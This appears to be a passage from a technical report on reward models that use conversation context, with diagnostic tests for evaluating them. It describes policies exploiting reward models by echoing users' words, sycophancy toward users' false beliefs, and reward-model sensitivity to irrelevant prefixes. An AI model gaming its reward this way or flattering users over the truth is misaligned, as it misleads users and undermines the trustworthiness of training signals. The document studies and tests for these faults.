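In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across the response achieved 86 percent of the gain, so most of the gain came from giving rewards earlier, and attention added little. A model judge preferred the attention-based policy to the standard one in 69 percent of comparisons, but Chan and colleagues don't report a similar comparison with the policy trained on evenly spread rewards.

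These experiments did not change the reward model's attention, but the formula shows what would happen. Suppose "satay", "with" and "peanuts" receive 2, 1 and 7 percent of the last token's attention, and the rest goes to the context and marker tokens. After rescaling, their shares are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. If AttnRM moves half of this attention to the context, the three weights halve but the shares stay the same. More attention to the conversation therefore has no direct effect on credit unless it also changes how attention is distributed within the reply.

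A context-trained reward model might, for example, focus on "peanuts" because of the allergy. This can end up rewarding the word, since attention weights are never negative and every token's credit has the same sign as the score. If satay scores 0.5 and the safe sauce scores 2.0, "peanuts" gets most of satay's small positive reward. Subtracting the average score of 1.25 from both makes satay's reward −0.75, and "peanuts" then gets most of the penalty. Chan and colleagues also warn that easier optimisation could make a policy overfit to a faulty reward model, although they saw no increase in overfitting in their own experiments.

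### Replies that echo the user

A reward model can also give context too much weight, or weight the wrong part of it. A policy can easily exploit this by repeating the conversation. In the multi-turn counselling run, one penalty targeted replies that repeated the patient's details back to them before asking a question. In a separate creative-writing experiment, Baldo and colleagues found stories that repeated a line from the prompt as a refrain.

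Some of the high-scoring replies in these examples echoed the user, but that doesn't show that matching the context raised their scores. Restating anything also makes a reply longer, and the extra length may have raised the scores instead. The warning sign is that the policy's replies overlap more and more with the user's words while independent ratings stay flat or fall.

To find the cause, a developer can add to a reply one sentence restating the user's message, and compare its effect on the score with that of an equally long sentence restating someone else's message. If both sentences raise the score, the reward model is probably rewarding length or style. If only the first does, the reward depends on overlap with the conversation. The test should include replies that restate the allergy but still recommend satay, because a reward model that rewards the restatement may miss the contradiction.

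### Agreement with the user's views

Sycophancy means agreeing with what a user believes at the expense of the truth. Training a reward model to respond to personal details could plausibly encourage it, because a user's opinion is part of the context just as an allergy is, though this link is an inference. The counselling experiments come closest to addressing this by penalizing unearned praise, such as calling a patient's ordinary remark "perfect" or "powerful", but praise is different from endorsing a false claim.

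To test whether a user's stated opinion affects the reward model's scores, a developer can take a factual question with one correct and one incorrect reply, and score both replies in three versions of the conversation: the user gives no opinion, believes the correct answer, or believes the incorrect one. The correct reply should lead by about the same margin each time. If its lead drops from 1.4 points to 0.3 when the user is wrong, the opinion is affecting the scores, even though the reward model still ranks the pair correctly.

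In this check, the same response should score higher after the conversation changes, unlike in a preference reversal, where the other response should move ahead. Training data need both kinds of example, or the reward model may learn that whatever a user says should decide the label. Questions of taste belong with the reversals, since a user's opinion of coriander is a good reason to change a recipe.

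### Irrelevant prefixes

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single irrelevant sentence can change a reward model's preference in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They trained a 7B Llama 2 model on questions from a legal-advice forum, then gave it two copies of the same reply, one with "I am a woman." added at the start. The model preferred the copy with the added sentence 98.8 percent of the time. Adding the sentence to the worse of two different replies lowered the model's accuracy from about 79 to 61 percent.

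The bias seems to come mostly from the preference data. Kumar and colleagues compared several base models that preferred different prefixes of this kind before training, but the reward models built from them mostly came to prefer the same ones. On Anthropic's data, where language models wrote the replies, the reward models preferred no prefix at all.

Kumar and colleagues put the prefixes in the replies, so they measured sensitivity to irrelevant text in the reply, not in the conversation. A reward model trained to use earlier turns could be similarly sensitive to irrelevant text in those turns, but that needs its own test. A developer can insert the sentence into an early user turn, keep both replies fixed, and record how much the gap between their scores changes. A consistent shift on questions where the sentence is irrelevant, such as how to convert miles to kilometres, indicates a fault.

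To fix this, they added three copies of each training pair with random prefixes and the original label. This greatly reduced the effect on accuracy, with little loss on ordinary pairs, and helped somewhat with prefixes that the model hadn't seen. The same augmentation could insert irrelevant sentences into the conversation history. It would also be useful alongside objectives such as DARM's, which encourages the reward to vary when the context changes and could otherwise encourage it to vary with irrelevant changes too.

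### Preferences applied in the wrong situation

*PairPref*, the benchmark on when a remembered preference should guide an answer, has 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the user's stored preference and request stay the same. In one pair, the user likes food spicy enough to numb the mouth and asks what to order. In the first situation she is eating alone, and in the second she is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping from the table sauce.

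The benchmark tested eight assistants, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. When they wrote their own answers, they applied the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 percent of the scored pairs, and both answers were appropriate in only 4 to 18 percent. They did better when choosing among four fixed replies, and the best model got both situations right in 66 percent of pairs. When a prompt explained that a true preference may not apply, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations in 54 percent of pairs, down from 71 percent.

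The benchmark found that assistants overuse context, but this isn't evidence that their reward models caused the overuse. The benchmark paper suggests that unequal attention to the preference and the situation may be one reason, but didn't test this.

The fixed replies make it easy to test a reward model directly. A developer can score the reply that follows the preference and an on-topic reply that sets it aside, both where the preference applies and where it doesn't. The preference-following reply should score higher where the preference applies, and the other reply should score higher where it doesn't. If the preference-following reply scores higher in both situations, the reward model is either overusing the preference or scoring that reply higher for other reasons.

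Removing the preference from the input separates these explanations. If the reply's lead in the wrong situation then disappears, the preference was causing it. The same control guards against an inflated pass rate. Five assistants given no stored preferences still chose the preference-following reply 30 to 40 percent of the time when it was appropriate and only 2 to 3 percent when it wasn't, because the situation and the wording of the replies partly revealed which reply was correct.
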